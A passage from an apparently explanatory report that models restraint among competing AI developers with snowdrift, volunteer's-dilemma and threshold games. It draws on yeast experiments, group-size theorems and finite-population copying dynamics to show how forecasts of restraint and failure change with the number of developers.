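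For a single group of five that plays repeatedly, the two meanings lead to very different forecasts. If players have permanent types, 22% of groups have no restrainer and fail every time, while the other 78% never fail. If all five players randomize again in each round, every group has a 22% chance of failure per round and a 92% chance of at least one failure in ten rounds. The average number of failures across many groups is the same in both cases. But there is only one group of leading AI developers, and a single disaster could be irreversible, so a forecaster has to say which meaning applies.

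In *Pure versus mixed strategists*, Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith observe that some theories treat a varied population of simple individuals as equivalent to a uniform population of variable ones, although natural selection acts differently on the two.

### Two experiments with yeast

Yeast provides a real example of the enzyme-making cells mentioned earlier, which are the restrainers. These cells make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose (table sugar) into glucose and fructose near the cell wall. Only about 1% of these simple sugars reach the cell that made the enzyme. The rest drift away and are eaten by any cell nearby.

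In 2009 Jeff Gore and colleagues created strains that do not make invertase and grew them together with producers. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on this line of research, reports that the two strains usually reached an equilibrium in which both survived. Snowdrift models predict this coexistence, and so do other games in which benefits do not rise in proportion to the number of contributors. The result therefore supports the general idea that each type has an advantage when rare, but does not test the equation for groups of N players.

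Two other studies of invertase limit what the example can show. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) reports that yeast does not always do best when every cell produces the enzyme, whereas in the shared-cost game universal restraint is best. The mixture may also be rare outside the laboratory, since *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (Bozdag and Greig, 2014) found that all 110 wild strains it examined made invertase.

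An experiment on a different set of yeast genes produced both kinds of mix. Yeast prefers glucose but can live on galactose if it switches on a group of genes called the GAL network, which takes resources to run. When both sugars are present, some genetically identical cells switch the network on and others leave it off. In *Negative frequency‐dependent interactions can underlie phenotypic heterogeneity in a clonal microbial population*, Healey, Axelrod and Gore (2016) engineered one strain that kept the network on and another that kept it off. They mixed the strains in 60 starting proportions and let them grow for 20 hours.

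Each strain outgrew the other when it was rare, and the two did equally well when about 40% of the cells had the network on. Adding galactose raised that share and adding glucose lowered it, much as changing r moves the mix in the snowdrift game. Cultures with many more "on" cells reached full density sooner, so the stable share was again not the best one for the population. As in the snowdrift game, the rare strategy has the advantage, but here the reason is competition for food rather than a shared job. An "on" cell gains less when more of its neighbors are also eating galactose.

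Healey and colleagues then let eight cultures of each engineered strain evolve for about 250 generations in the two sugars. All sixteen ended up with a mixture of "on" and "off" cells. In the eight that began with the network off, "on" mutants appeared and came to coexist with the original strain, giving a population of two fixed types. The eight that began with the network on came to consist mainly of randomizers, in which genetically identical cells could be either on or off. They could not explain why the starting strain made this difference. Because the sugars were the same in all sixteen cultures, knowing the payoffs would not have been enough to predict which kind of mix would evolve.

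## How the mix changes as the number of players grows

A forecast for five developers no longer applies if a sixth joins the race or two of the five merge. Solving the equilibrium equation for other group sizes shows how much the forecast changes. The game is still the shared-cost one, in which one restrainer is enough, the cost is still half the benefit, and the groups still come from an infinitely large population. With the benefit b set to 1, the average payoff is 1 minus the chance that nobody restrains, minus the average cost per player.

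| Group size (N) | Share of restrainers | Expected restrainers per group | Chance that nobody restrains | Average cost per player | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1.33 | 11% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.33 | 17% | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 26% | 1.30 | 22% | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.28 | 25% | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 1.26 | 28% | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| No limit | Approaches 0 | 1.26 | 28% | 0 | 0.72 |

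### A smaller share but a similar number

As groups grow from two players to ten, the share of restrainers falls by about four fifths, but the expected number of restrainers in a group falls by only 4%. A low share in a large group therefore does not indicate that restraint has collapsed.

The chance that nobody restrains still more than doubles, because larger groups vary more in how many restrainers they have. A pair cannot have more than two. Very large groups average about the same number as pairs, but 13% of them have three or more, which is more than they need, while others have none. Most of the increase comes at small group sizes. Going from two players to five adds 11 percentage points to the chance that nobody restrains, and going from five to ten adds only three.

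The expected number of restrainers stays so steady only when r is near 0.5.

| Cost-to-benefit ratio (r) | Expected restrainers, N = 2 | N = 5 | No limit | Chance that nobody restrains, N = 2 | N = 5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 2.84 | 3.61 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 11% | 22% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 67% | 77% | 81% |

When restrainers give up little, larger groups contain more of them and still fail more often. At r = 0.1 the chance of failure is small in every row, but it is about ten times higher in very large groups than in pairs. For forecasting rare disasters, that relative increase matters as well as the absolute numbers.

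### Why the players earn slightly more

The average payoff rises with group size even though the job fails more often. From N = 2 to N = 10, the extra failures lower the average payoff by 0.14, but the average cost per player falls from 0.22 to 0.04, which raises the payoff by 0.18. The average cost falls because the total cost to a successful group is c, however many members it has.

This result depends on splitting the cost. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) point out in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that in the volunteer's dilemma, where every restrainer pays in full, the average payoff at the stable mix is b − c for every group size. The share of restrainers in that game is 1 − r^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody restrains is r^(N/(N−1)). At r = 0.5, that chance rises from 25% in pairs to 42% in groups of five, and it approaches 50% in very large groups.

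In the shared-cost game, developers could therefore welcome new entrants even though they increase the risk to everyone else. Going from five players to ten raises the players' average payoff by about 1% and raises the chance of failure from 22% to 25%.

### The limit for very large groups

The share of restrainers goes to zero as N grows, so it is a poor quantity to follow. Fontanari and Santos follow the expected number of restrainers in a group instead, y = Nx. The equilibrium condition is

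r(1 − x)ᴺ + Nx(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ − r = 0.

Substitute x = y/N. As N grows with y fixed, both (1 − y/N)ᴺ and (1 − y/N)ᴺ⁻¹ approach e⁻ʸ, and the condition becomes

re⁻ʸ + ye⁻ʸ − r = 0.

Multiplying by eʸ and rearranging gives

r = y/(eʸ − 1).

The right side falls steadily from 1 to 0 as y increases, so each r between 0 and 1 has exactly one solution. At r = 0.5, the solution is y = 1.256, and the chance that nobody restrains is e⁻ʸ, or 28%.

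The share of restrainers in a large group is then roughly y/N. This approximation works well even for fairly small groups. At r = 0.5, it gives 12.6% for ten players, where the exact share is 12.8%, and 25% for five players, where the exact share is 26%.

Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, had already derived an equivalent equation for this limit, for players who meet once and each choose at random. They also showed that the number of restrainers in a large group approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which usually describes counts of events that are each unlikely but have many chances to happen. In their analysis, the chance of success falls with each added player, toward a value that depends only on r.

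Zheng and colleagues offer a different shortcut for large groups:

x = 2(1 − r)/[(N − 1)(2 − r)].

The shortcut correctly makes the share of restrainers fall in proportion to 1/N, but its coefficient is wrong unless r is close to 1, as Fontanari and Santos note. At r = 0.5 and N = 10, it gives a share of 7% instead of the correct 13%. A forecaster who used it would put the chance that nobody restrains at 46% instead of 25%.

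The error comes from treating x as small and dropping every term beyond x². Although x is small in a large group, the dropped terms contain powers of Nx, which is not small (about 1.26 here). The shortcut is exact for N = 2, where the equation has no higher terms, so checking it against the two-driver game will not reveal the error. Zheng and colleagues drew their curves from the full equation, so the error does not affect their curves.

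### Do larger groups really fail more often?

The model predicts that in larger groups, each player restrains less often and the group as a whole fails more often. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the first prediction but typically find no evidence for the second.

Weesie and Franzen ran one such test by mailing questionnaires to students at the University of Berne, and 465 returned usable answers. Each student read about a group of two, four or eight players and chose whether to volunteer for a job. If the job was done, everyone gained 100 points, but doing it meant a loss of either 40 or 80 points. The results below come from the versions where volunteers split this loss. Weesie and Franzen calculated the observed success rates, and hence the failure rates here, from the share of students who volunteered.

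| Cost | Group size | Volunteers, predicted | Volunteers, observed | Failure, predicted | Failure, implied by the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 75% | 66% | 6% | 12% |
| 40 | 4 | 40% | 41% | 13% | 12% |
| 40 | 8 | 20% | 22% | 17% | 14% |
| 80 | 2 | 33% | 53% | 45% | 22% |
| 80 | 4 | 13% | 25% | 57% | 32% |
| 80 | 8 | 6% | 29% | 61% | 6% |

The model predicts behavior well at the lower cost. At the higher cost, 29% of students in groups of eight volunteered, almost five times the predicted share, which implies a failure rate of 6% instead of the predicted 61%. Only 42 students answered that version, so the 29% could easily be off by 7 points, but even 22% would imply a failure rate of only 14%. A group fails only if every member refuses, so in a large group a small error in the share who volunteer greatly changes the failure rate.

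The students chose only once and could not learn from results, so the experiment tests the equilibrium but not the evolutionary process that is supposed to lead to it. Still, a forecaster has better grounds for predicting a lower share of restrainers in a larger group than for predicting more failures.

In some models, success can become more likely as the group grows. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, find that this can happen when the cost of volunteering is low enough and falls exponentially with the number of volunteers, which is faster than an equal split. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, let players differ in what restraint costs them, as AI developers surely do. They find that the chance of success need not move in one direction as the group grows, although average welfare always rises.

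### A theorem about group size

The fall in the share of restrainers is not peculiar to the shared-cost game. Peña and Nöldeke prove that a larger group lowers every share at which the gain function is zero, under two conditions:

- The gains from switching depend on how many others restrain, but not directly on N.
- The number of such shares between 0 and 1 stays the same as N changes.

The theorem covers tipping points as well as stable mixes. The shared-cost game meets both conditions because its gains are b − c and −c/(k + 1) for any N and change sign only once.

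The proof rests on an identity that connects the gain functions for neighboring group sizes:

gainₙ(x) = gainₙ₊₁(x) − (x/n) × slope of gainₙ₊₁ at x.

The identity comes from adding one player to a group of n, the smaller group size. If the newcomer is a racer, which has probability 1 − x, nobody's gain from switching changes. If it is a restrainer, which has probability x, each of the other players moves one step along the list of gains. The two gain functions therefore differ by x times the average step. The slope of gainₙ₊₁ is n times that average step, because a small rise in x makes each of a player's n companions slightly more likely to restrain.

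At the larger group's stable mix, the gain is zero and the slope is negative, so by the identity the gain in the smaller group is positive. Restraint would still be spreading in the smaller group at that share, so its stable mix has a higher share of restrainers. With r = 0.5, for example, the stable mix for three players is 44% restrainers, and the slope there is −0.76. The identity gives a gain of (0.44/2) × 0.76, or about 0.17, for groups of two, where the share of restrainers rises to 67%.

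At a tipping point the slope is positive, so the signs reverse. Restraint would shrink in the smaller group at the larger group's tipping point, so the smaller group needs more restrainers for restraint to start spreading.

A larger group can thus reduce the share of restrainers in the stable mix while also reducing the share needed at the start to reach it. Peña and Nöldeke give an example in which success requires three restrainers, each restrainer gives up 1, and everyone gains 5 if the group succeeds. Going from five players to six lowers the stable share of restrainers from 76% to 63%, but it also lowers the tipping point from 24% to 20%. A population that starts with 22% restrainers therefore ends up with none if it plays in groups of five, but with 63% if it plays in groups of six.

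The second condition can fail when an extra player removes the stable mix. In another of their examples, four restrainers are needed and success is worth 2.8 times the cost to each. Groups of five have a stable mix and a tipping point, but groups of six have neither, and every population ends up all racers. Adding players can remove stable mixes and tipping points only in pairs, and cannot create new ones.

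Animals that watch for predators while they feed show the harmful effect. Peña and Nöldeke describe the decline of vigilance in larger groups as one of the most replicated findings in behavioral ecology. One alert animal can warn the rest, much as one restrainer can be enough for a group. But a larger group also makes each member less likely to be the one a predator catches, so the pattern is not a clean test of the theorem.

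### When new developers change the payoffs

The first condition is hard to meet in an AI race, because a new developer may take customers from the others or add a risk of its own. Either would make the gains from switching depend directly on N.

Peña and Nöldeke extend part of their result to games in which the gains from restraint depend on group size. Suppose the gains change sign once, from positive to negative, as more of the other players restrain, and a larger group never raises any of them. The stable share of restrainers then still falls as N grows. It falls more steeply than when the gains are fixed, because the lower gains add to the effect of group size itself. The result no longer holds for tipping points, which can move either way.

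In the earlier example, each racing developer has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. Each additional racer makes disaster more likely whatever any one developer does, so holding back alone achieves less. When the cost of restraint rises from 0.05 to 0.15 as more rivals hold back, the stable mix is 22% restrainers with five developers, about 14% with six and 5% with seven. With eight, a developer loses by holding back even when all the others race, so the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. But in the shared-cost game, some restrainers survive at every group size.

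The version with a fixed cost of 0.08 is a matching game, and its tipping point rises from 46% restrainers with five developers to 76% with ten. The theorem predicts the opposite when payoffs do not depend on N. A population with half its players restraining would move toward universal restraint in groups of five and universal racing in groups of ten.

### Groups that form and dissolve

The models so far keep every group the same size. Fontanari and Santos instead let players join and leave groups, using a model that sociologists developed in the 1960s for gatherings such as pedestrians on a sidewalk. Lone players join others at one rate, and players in groups leave at another. Groups change much faster than strategies, so each player experiences many group sizes before it reconsiders its strategy.

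In all the cases they examined, restrainers were at least as common as in groups fixed at the average size. If restraint required a small enough sacrifice, racers disappeared, which cannot happen in the fixed groups of two or more considered above. This is because players are sometimes alone. A lone restrainer does the job and gets b − c, while a lone racer gets nothing.

Suppose a player spends half its games alone and half in pairs, in a population where everyone else restrains. Racing loses b − c when the player is alone and saves c/2 when it has a partner. Racing therefore does worse than restraining whenever b − c exceeds c/2, which happens when r is below 2/3. At r = 0.8 some racers survive, but the share of restrainers is 67%, twice the 33% for players who always meet in pairs.

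The size of this effect depends on whether the modeller averages over groups or over players. If half of all groups are single players and half are pairs, only a third of the players are alone. Averaging over players instead of groups lowers the critical r from 2/3 to 1/2.

The choice of average matters even more for Fontanari and Santos's result on groups that attract newcomers in proportion to their size. Universal restraint then remains stable for any r below about 0.61, however large the average group becomes. At r = 0.8, about 2.6% of players still restrain in the limit of large average group size, whereas the share in fixed groups goes to zero. But if the average is over players, the critical r for universal restraint also goes to zero, because almost everyone is in a large group.

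Peña and Nöldeke (2016), in *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, explain why averaging group size over groups and averaging it over players can lead to different conclusions. More variation in group size raises the size a typical player experiences, since large groups contain more players. In the volunteer's dilemma, more variation in the experienced size promotes restraint if its average stays the same, but a higher average discourages restraint.

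Variation in group size can prevent a population from dividing into restrainers and racers. Brännström, Gross and colleagues (2011), in *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation*, simulated players who could choose any level of effort. When players always met in pairs, they split into high and low contributors. When they played alone or in threes with equal probability, they did not split, although the average group size was still two.

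An AI developer would be alone if it faced a danger that no rival's restraint could prevent, such as a fault that ruins only its own product. A disaster that harms everyone is not such a danger. The result that racers can disappear therefore applies to a developer's private risks, and is no reason to expect every developer to show restraint over a shared risk.

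## When several must hold back or only a few may race

One developer holding back may not be enough to avert a shared danger. Success may instead require that at least M players hold back, or that at most L players race, where M and L don't depend on the size of the group. The two rules describe the same game when the number of players is fixed, since at most one racer among five players means at least four restrainers, but they lead to opposite predictions when another developer joins.

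### At least M must hold back

Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, add a minimum number of restrainers to the shared-cost game. One of their examples is a levee of sandbags that has to go up before a flood. Too few workers will not finish in time, while extra workers lighten everyone's load. In a group with k restrainers, the payoffs are:

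| | Fewer than M restrain | M or more restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Restrainer | −c/M | b − c/k |
| Racer | 0 | b |

Restrainers who fall short of M spend c/M each and get nothing for it. A player's gain from switching to restraint is therefore

- −c/M when fewer than M − 1 others restrain, because the effort is wasted
- b − c/M when exactly M − 1 others restrain, because the player completes the required number
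- −c/(j + 1) when j others restrain and j is at least M, because the job would get done anyway.

For any M from 2 to N − 1, as long as c/M is less than b, the advantage of restraint over racing is negative, then positive, then negative again as the number of other restrainers rises. Restrainers do worse than racers when restrainers are rare, so a population of racers stays that way. With M = 1, a few restrainers were enough for their share to start rising.

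The gain function weighs the chance of being decisive against the average cost:

gain(x) = b × (probability that exactly M − 1 companions restrain) − c × (average of 1/max(M, j + 1)),

where j is the number of companions who restrain and max picks the larger of the two numbers.

Suppose three of five developers must hold back, with benefit b = 1 and cost c = 0.5. When half the population restrains, a player has a 0.375 chance of being the one who completes the three. Because b = 1, the expected gain from restraint is also 0.375, which exceeds its average cost of 0.15, so restraint spreads. The gain and the cost are equal at about 21% restrainers, where both are 0.165, and at about 83%, where both are 0.119. A population that starts below the tipping point at 21% ends up all racers, and one that starts above it moves to the stable mix at 83%.

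As the cost rises, the tipping point moves up and the stable mix moves down until they meet. Souza and colleagues prove that this happens at a single critical cost-to-benefit ratio for each N and M. In the five-player example, the critical ratio is about 1.24, and they meet at about 53% restrainers. Above that ratio, every population ends up with only racers. Because the critical ratio is greater than 1, restraint can survive even when the whole job costs more than it is worth to any one player. This is possible because no restrainer ever bears more than a third of the cost.

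Souza and colleagues plot the equilibria for groups of 20 with M between 1 and 20. At r = 0.5, their equation gives the following values.

| Restrainers required (M) | Tipping point | Stable share of restrainers | Chance of failure at the stable share | Critical r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6% | 27% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 11% | 38% | 8% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30% | 67% | 3% | 1.9 |
| 15 | 52% | 90% | 1% | 3.2 |
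| 20 | 82% | 100% | 0% | 20 |

A stricter requirement leads to more restraint and fewer failures, as long as the population starts above the tipping point. The last row, like the moratorium that needs everyone, is a matching game, so it has no mix of restrainers and racers.

The low failure rates depend on restrainers splitting the cost. In this model the job has a fixed total cost, so when ten restrainers are required, each bears at most a tenth of it. A delay has no fixed total to divide. If each restrainer bears the full cost, as in Nöldeke and Peña's game, a mix exists only when the cost is below the highest possible chance that one player's restraint is decisive. When three of five players must restrain, that chance never exceeds 0.375, so a cost of 0.5 leaves no restrainers, compared with 83% when they split it.

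The tipping point comes from the risk of wasted effort. Peña and colleagues consider threshold games that remove this risk because restrainers make a sacrifice only if enough of them come forward. The gains from switching to restraint then never start out negative, and for any M below N there is exactly one stable mix. In the five-player example where restrainers share the sacrifice, the mix is again about 83%, but the population now reaches it from any starting point that includes both kinds of player. A pledge to pause only if at least two of the other four developers also pause would have this structure. It would work only if developers could check one another's compliance before giving anything up.

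### At most L may race

Some dangers depend on how many players shirk. In *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024) give the example of a hacker who looks for computers left open by employees who ignored security instructions. The hacker attacks an organization only if it has enough open computers, so the organization's safety depends on the number of careless employees, and hiring additional careful employees does not help. Their other example is Arabian babblers, songbirds that either join a sentinel in calling at a bird of prey or hide in a thicket. The bird of prey is more likely to move on if few babblers are hiding, because it has less reason to wait for them to come out.

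In their model, everyone gets a benefit of 1 if at most L players race. Each restrainer pays the full cost c whether or not the group succeeds. A racer gets the benefit if at most L − 1 of its N − 1 companions race, because the racer itself uses up one of the places. A restrainer gets the benefit if at most L companions race. The player's choice therefore matters only when exactly L companions race. If it restrains, the group stays at the cap, and if it races, the group exceeds it. The gain function is the probability of this event minus the cost:

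gain(x) = C(N − 1, L) × (1 − x)ᴸ × xᴺ⁻¹⁻ᴸ − c.

The share of restrainers stays constant when a player's chance of being the deciding player equals the cost. That chance is zero when everyone restrains or everyone races (for N greater than L + 1), and it has a single peak in between. If the cost is below that peak, two mixes meet this condition. The one with more restrainers is stable, and the other is the tipping point.

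Let L = 1 and c = 0.2. The condition becomes

(N − 1)(1 − x)xᴺ⁻² = 0.2.

With three players this is 2x(1 − x) = 0.2, with solutions x = 0.887 and x = 0.113. The stable mix is therefore 89% restrainers, and everyone ends up racing if fewer than 11% restrain. For five players the condition is 4(1 − x)x³ = 0.2, with solutions of about 0.94 and 0.45. The table extends the calculation to larger groups.

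| Group size (N) | Stable share of restrainers | Share of racers beyond which everyone ends up racing | Chance of failure at the mix | Average payoff at the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 89% | 3.5% | 0.787 |
| 5 | 94% | 55% | 3.2% | 0.780 |
| 10 | 97% | 27% | 3.0% | 0.775 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5% | 2.9% | 0.772 |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0 | 2.8% | 0.772 |

If one restrainer were enough and the cost were still 0.2, the stable share of restrainers would fall from 55% with three players to 33% with five and 16% with ten. With a cap on racers, the share rises with group size instead.

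### The reversal when a sixth developer joins

In an earlier example, success required at least three restrainers, each of whom gave up a fifth of the benefit. In a group of five, this is the same as allowing at most two racers. With a sixth player the two rules differ, because three restrainers would leave three racers, one more than the second rule allows.

| | Tipping point | Stable share of restrainers | Chance of failure at the mix |
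|---|---|---|---|
| Five players | 24% | 76% | 9% |
| Six players, at least three must restrain | 20% | 63% | 14% |
| Six players, at most two may race | 37% | 80% | 9% |

When a sixth player joins a group of five and three restrainers are still enough, the others have less need to hold back because the newcomer might restrain. If the limit instead stays at two racers, the group needs a fourth restrainer. Under that limit, at the five-player mix, the sixth player makes it more likely that exactly two of a player's companions race. Players then do better by restraining than by racing, so restraint spreads until both do equally well again. At the old tipping point, the extra player makes it more likely that the group has already exceeded the limit. Restraint then more often achieves nothing, so the population must start with more restrainers for restraint to take hold.

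The earlier theorem about group size still holds under a cap, but it applies to racers instead of restrainers. The gains from switching now depend on the number of other racers, so the racers' share falls at both points.

As groups grow, the range of starting points that lead to the mix shrinks quickly, and Peña and colleagues show that it shrinks to nothing. With a cap of one racer and a cost of 0.2, a population that starts with half its members racing ends up with 94% restrainers if it plays in groups of five, but with none if it plays in groups of ten. A forecast of 97% restraint among ten developers is therefore unreliable without evidence that more than 73% of the population already holds back.

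They also prove that the average payoff at the mix always falls as the group grows, but the chance of success can rise or fall. The chance of success equals the average payoff plus the average cost per player, c times x. A larger group lowers the payoff and raises x. When the cost of restraint is low, the rise in x has the larger effect and success becomes more likely. When the cost is close to the highest level that allows a mix, the fall in payoff has the larger effect and success becomes less likely. A small difference in cost can change the result. With a cap of one racer, increasing the group from three players to ten makes success more likely at a cost of 0.305 but less likely at 0.31. By contrast, Nöldeke and Peña prove that under a fixed minimum of two or more restrainers who bear the full cost, restraint, payoff and the chance of success all fall with group size.

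A looser cap on racers can lead to more failures at the stable mix. At a cost of 0.1, very large groups succeed 99.4% of the time when one player may race and 93.7% of the time when four may. With a looser cap, the number of racers varies more from group to group, so a player is less likely to find exactly L companions racing. Each player's restraint is then less likely to affect the outcome, and restraint can collapse altogether. At a cost of 0.2, a mix exists at every group size if the cap is three or lower. With a cap of four it disappears in groups of more than 88, and with a cap of five in groups of more than 22. If restraint costs half the benefit or more, no cap of one or more racers can sustain a mix in any group that needs at least two restrainers.

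A rule can also require a proportion of developers to hold back, such as half. Nöldeke and Peña report an argument by the political economists Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal that, when restrainers bear the full cost, no mix of restrainers and racers survives in large enough groups, however small the cost. If half must restrain at a cost of 0.2, a mix exists with 16 players but not with 18, because one player's choice becomes too unlikely to decide whether the group reaches half.

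### Which rule fits dangerous AI development

A minimum number of restrainers suits work that protects everyone once enough developers have done it. If three laboratories' research is enough to produce a reliable test for dangerous models, three are still enough when a sixth laboratory starts up, so long as it uses the test. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how far safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so a modeller has no empirical basis for choosing the minimum, M.

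A cap on the number of racers suits dangers that come from the racers themselves. The strictest cap is zero, and several accounts of AI risk imply it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one racer far enough ahead of safety research exposes everyone to disaster. Roussel and colleagues let the winner's level of safety determine the risk, although they point out that in reality the loser might also build a superintelligence and affect the risk. With a cap of zero, the population ends up either all restraining or all racing, so there is no mix to forecast. At a cost of 0.2, universal restraint requires that more than 67% of developers restrain at the start when five interact, and more than 84% when ten do.

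*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the "unilateralist's curse" to AI firms. As the number of uncoordinated actors grows, so does the chance that one of them takes a harmful step by mistake, even if all of them are altruistic. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 23% with five developers and 40% with ten.

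A cap above zero on the number of racers makes sense only if the world can cope with one or two but not with three. For example, an inspection agency might have enough staff to supervise only two frontier projects at once. Without such a limit, risk probably rises with each racer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models risk this way. A catastrophe can start at any laboratory and destroys what all of them stand to gain, and each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power goes to making models more capable. In an illustrative scenario with three laboratories, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% if a common rule slows them all. If only one adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

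Neither threshold rule describes Gan's model exactly, because every change in a laboratory's pace alters the risk. A forecaster who believes in gradual risk should fill in the list of gains from switching directly. The result may be a matching game without a stable mix, as in the earlier example of independent 10% risks.

The most useful evidence would show how the total danger changes when one more developer races and the others carry on as before. Gan considers two assumptions. In one, the industry's total risk at a given pace is the same however many laboratories share it, and adding laboratories makes each race harder. In the other, each new laboratory brings its own risk. Individual laboratories may then slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Records of serious failures could help choose between these assumptions. A second racer adds little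 danger if models from different developers fail in the same way under the same conditions, but each racer adds a separate chance of disaster if their failures are unrelated.

Evidence about safety research would help test the other rule, which requires a fixed minimum of restrainers. That rule is plausible if racers adopt the methods that restrainers publish and the racers' models then fail less often. If racers ignore the methods, or have to slow down to adopt them, the number of racers matters more.

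Counting racers is difficult because a company's strongest models may be private. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see a firm's internal progress, since the firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Audits could shorten this delay. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, so signing it does not make a company a restrainer.

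Under any rule with a tipping point, a forecaster also needs to know how many developers hold back today. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing the frontier, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The model counts only developers that actually slow down. It also shows why a developer might support restraint and still race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk has said he joined the race because he believed superintelligence would arrive anyway. In the model, a developer who believes this puts the chance of being decisive near zero, too low to justify any realistic loss from holding back. If enough others are racing, the belief is correct, and each developer that acts on it makes it more accurate for the rest.

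## Recalculating the mix for a small population

The mixes calculated so far come from models with infinitely many players, where one player's choice has no effect on the share of restrainers and chance cannot eliminate a strategy. In a small population of Z players who copy higher earners, the share of restrainers is lower, sometimes zero, and every mix is temporary.

### Drawing groups without replacement

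In a small population, racers meet restrainers more often than restrainers meet each other, because a restrainer cannot be its own companion. If three of ten players restrain, each restrainer has two other restrainers among its nine potential companions, or 22%, while each racer has three, or 33%. In an infinite population, both figures would be 30%.

If k of the Z players restrain, the probability that exactly j of a player's N − 1 companions restrain is

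C(K, j) × C(Z − 1 − K, N − 1 − j)/C(Z − 1, N − 1),

where K is k − 1 for a restrainer and k for a racer. This hypergeometric probability replaces the binomial one. In the shared-cost game, where one restrainer is enough, the average payoffs again have short forms:

- f_D = b[1 − C(Z − 1 − k, N − 1)/C(Z − 1, N − 1)]
- f_C = b − c × [Z/(Nk)] × [1 − C(Z − k, N)/C(Z, N)]

Any term that picks more players than are available counts as zero.

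In groups of five with b = 1 and c = 0.5, racers have an average payoff of 0.88 and restrainers 0.69 when three of the population's ten players restrain. In an infinite population with the same 30% share of restrainers, racers average 0.76 and restrainers 0.72. The racers' lead is therefore about five times as large in the small population.

### The copying rule

Souza and colleagues let players revise their strategies in pairs. At each step, the model picks two players at random, and one copies the other's strategy with probability

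1/(1 + e^(−β × difference)),

where the difference is the other player's average payoff minus its own. This is the S-shaped Fermi rule, and β is the strength of selection, which sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0, a player copies half the time whatever the other earns. If the other earns 0.5 more, the probability is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 10. Players occasionally copy someone who earns less, but a high β makes this rare.

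The strength of selection affects how fast the population moves, but not the share at which restrainers and racers do equally well. The expected change in the share of restrainers is proportional to

(k/Z) × [(Z − k)/Z] × tanh[β × gain(k)/2],

which has the same sign as the gain function. This depends on players comparing average payoffs. If they compared the results of single games, luck could move the balance point.

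If players only copy one another and never experiment, a strategy that nobody uses cannot return. A population that becomes all restrainers or all racers therefore stays that way. From any mix, a chance run of copying can lead to either state. Such a run may be very improbable, but it has some chance of happening in any period, so every finite population eventually reaches one of the two states. Until then, the population fluctuates around the stable mix.

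### Can one restrainer spread?

In an infinite population, restraint can always spread from a few players in the shared-cost game if the cost is less than the benefit. The condition for restraint to spread is stricter in a finite population.

Suppose that one player restrains and the other Z − 1 race. The restrainer does the job alone in every group it joins and gets b − c. A racer gets b if the restrainer is in its group and nothing otherwise. The restrainer has N − 1 companions out of Z − 1 possible ones, so any given racer is among them with probability (N − 1)/(Z − 1). The restrainer earns more than the average racer if

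b − c > b(N − 1)/(Z − 1).

Dividing by b and rearranging gives

(Z − N)/(Z − 1) > r.

With ten players and r = 0.5, restraint can spread from one player in groups of five, where the left side is 0.56, but not in groups of six, where it is 0.44. If a single restrainer fails the test, any larger number of restrainers would also earn less than the racers, so the model predicts no mix.

The test also shows that restraint can spread only if the population size Z exceeds (N − r)/(1 − r). For groups of five, that means a population of at least 6 at r = 0.1, 10 at r = 0.5 and 42 at r = 0.9. The table shows how the mix at r = 0.5 changes as the population grows.

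| Population size (Z), groups of five | (Z − N)/(Z − 1) | Number of restrainers at the mix | Share of restrainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | None | 0% |
| 10 | 0.56 | Between 1 and 2 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.79 | Between 3 and 4 | 19% |
| 50 | 0.92 | Between 11 and 12 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.96 | Between 24 and 25 | 25% |
| No limit | 1 | | 26% |

The infinite-population figure is a good approximation for a hundred players. For ten, it is twice the correct share.

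### Five developers who all affect one another

If five developers all affect one another and learn only from one another, both N and Z are 5. The left side of the test is then zero, so restraint cannot spread, however small c is. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, every racer gets 1 as long as anyone restrains, while a restrainer gets 0.5 if it is alone and at most 0.875 if anyone races. Racers therefore earn more in any mixed group, and restrainers tend to copy them. The first four developers to give up restraint each gain by it. The fifth, earning 0.5 while its four rivals earn 1, copies them, and all five end up with 0. Nobody then earns more than anyone else, so copying cannot restore restraint. The infinite-population model predicts 26% restrainers for the same payoffs.

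This result depends on the learning rule. A lone restrainer that worked out its best reply instead of copying others would keep restraining, because a payoff of 0.5 is better than the 0 it would get by racing.

### Spite

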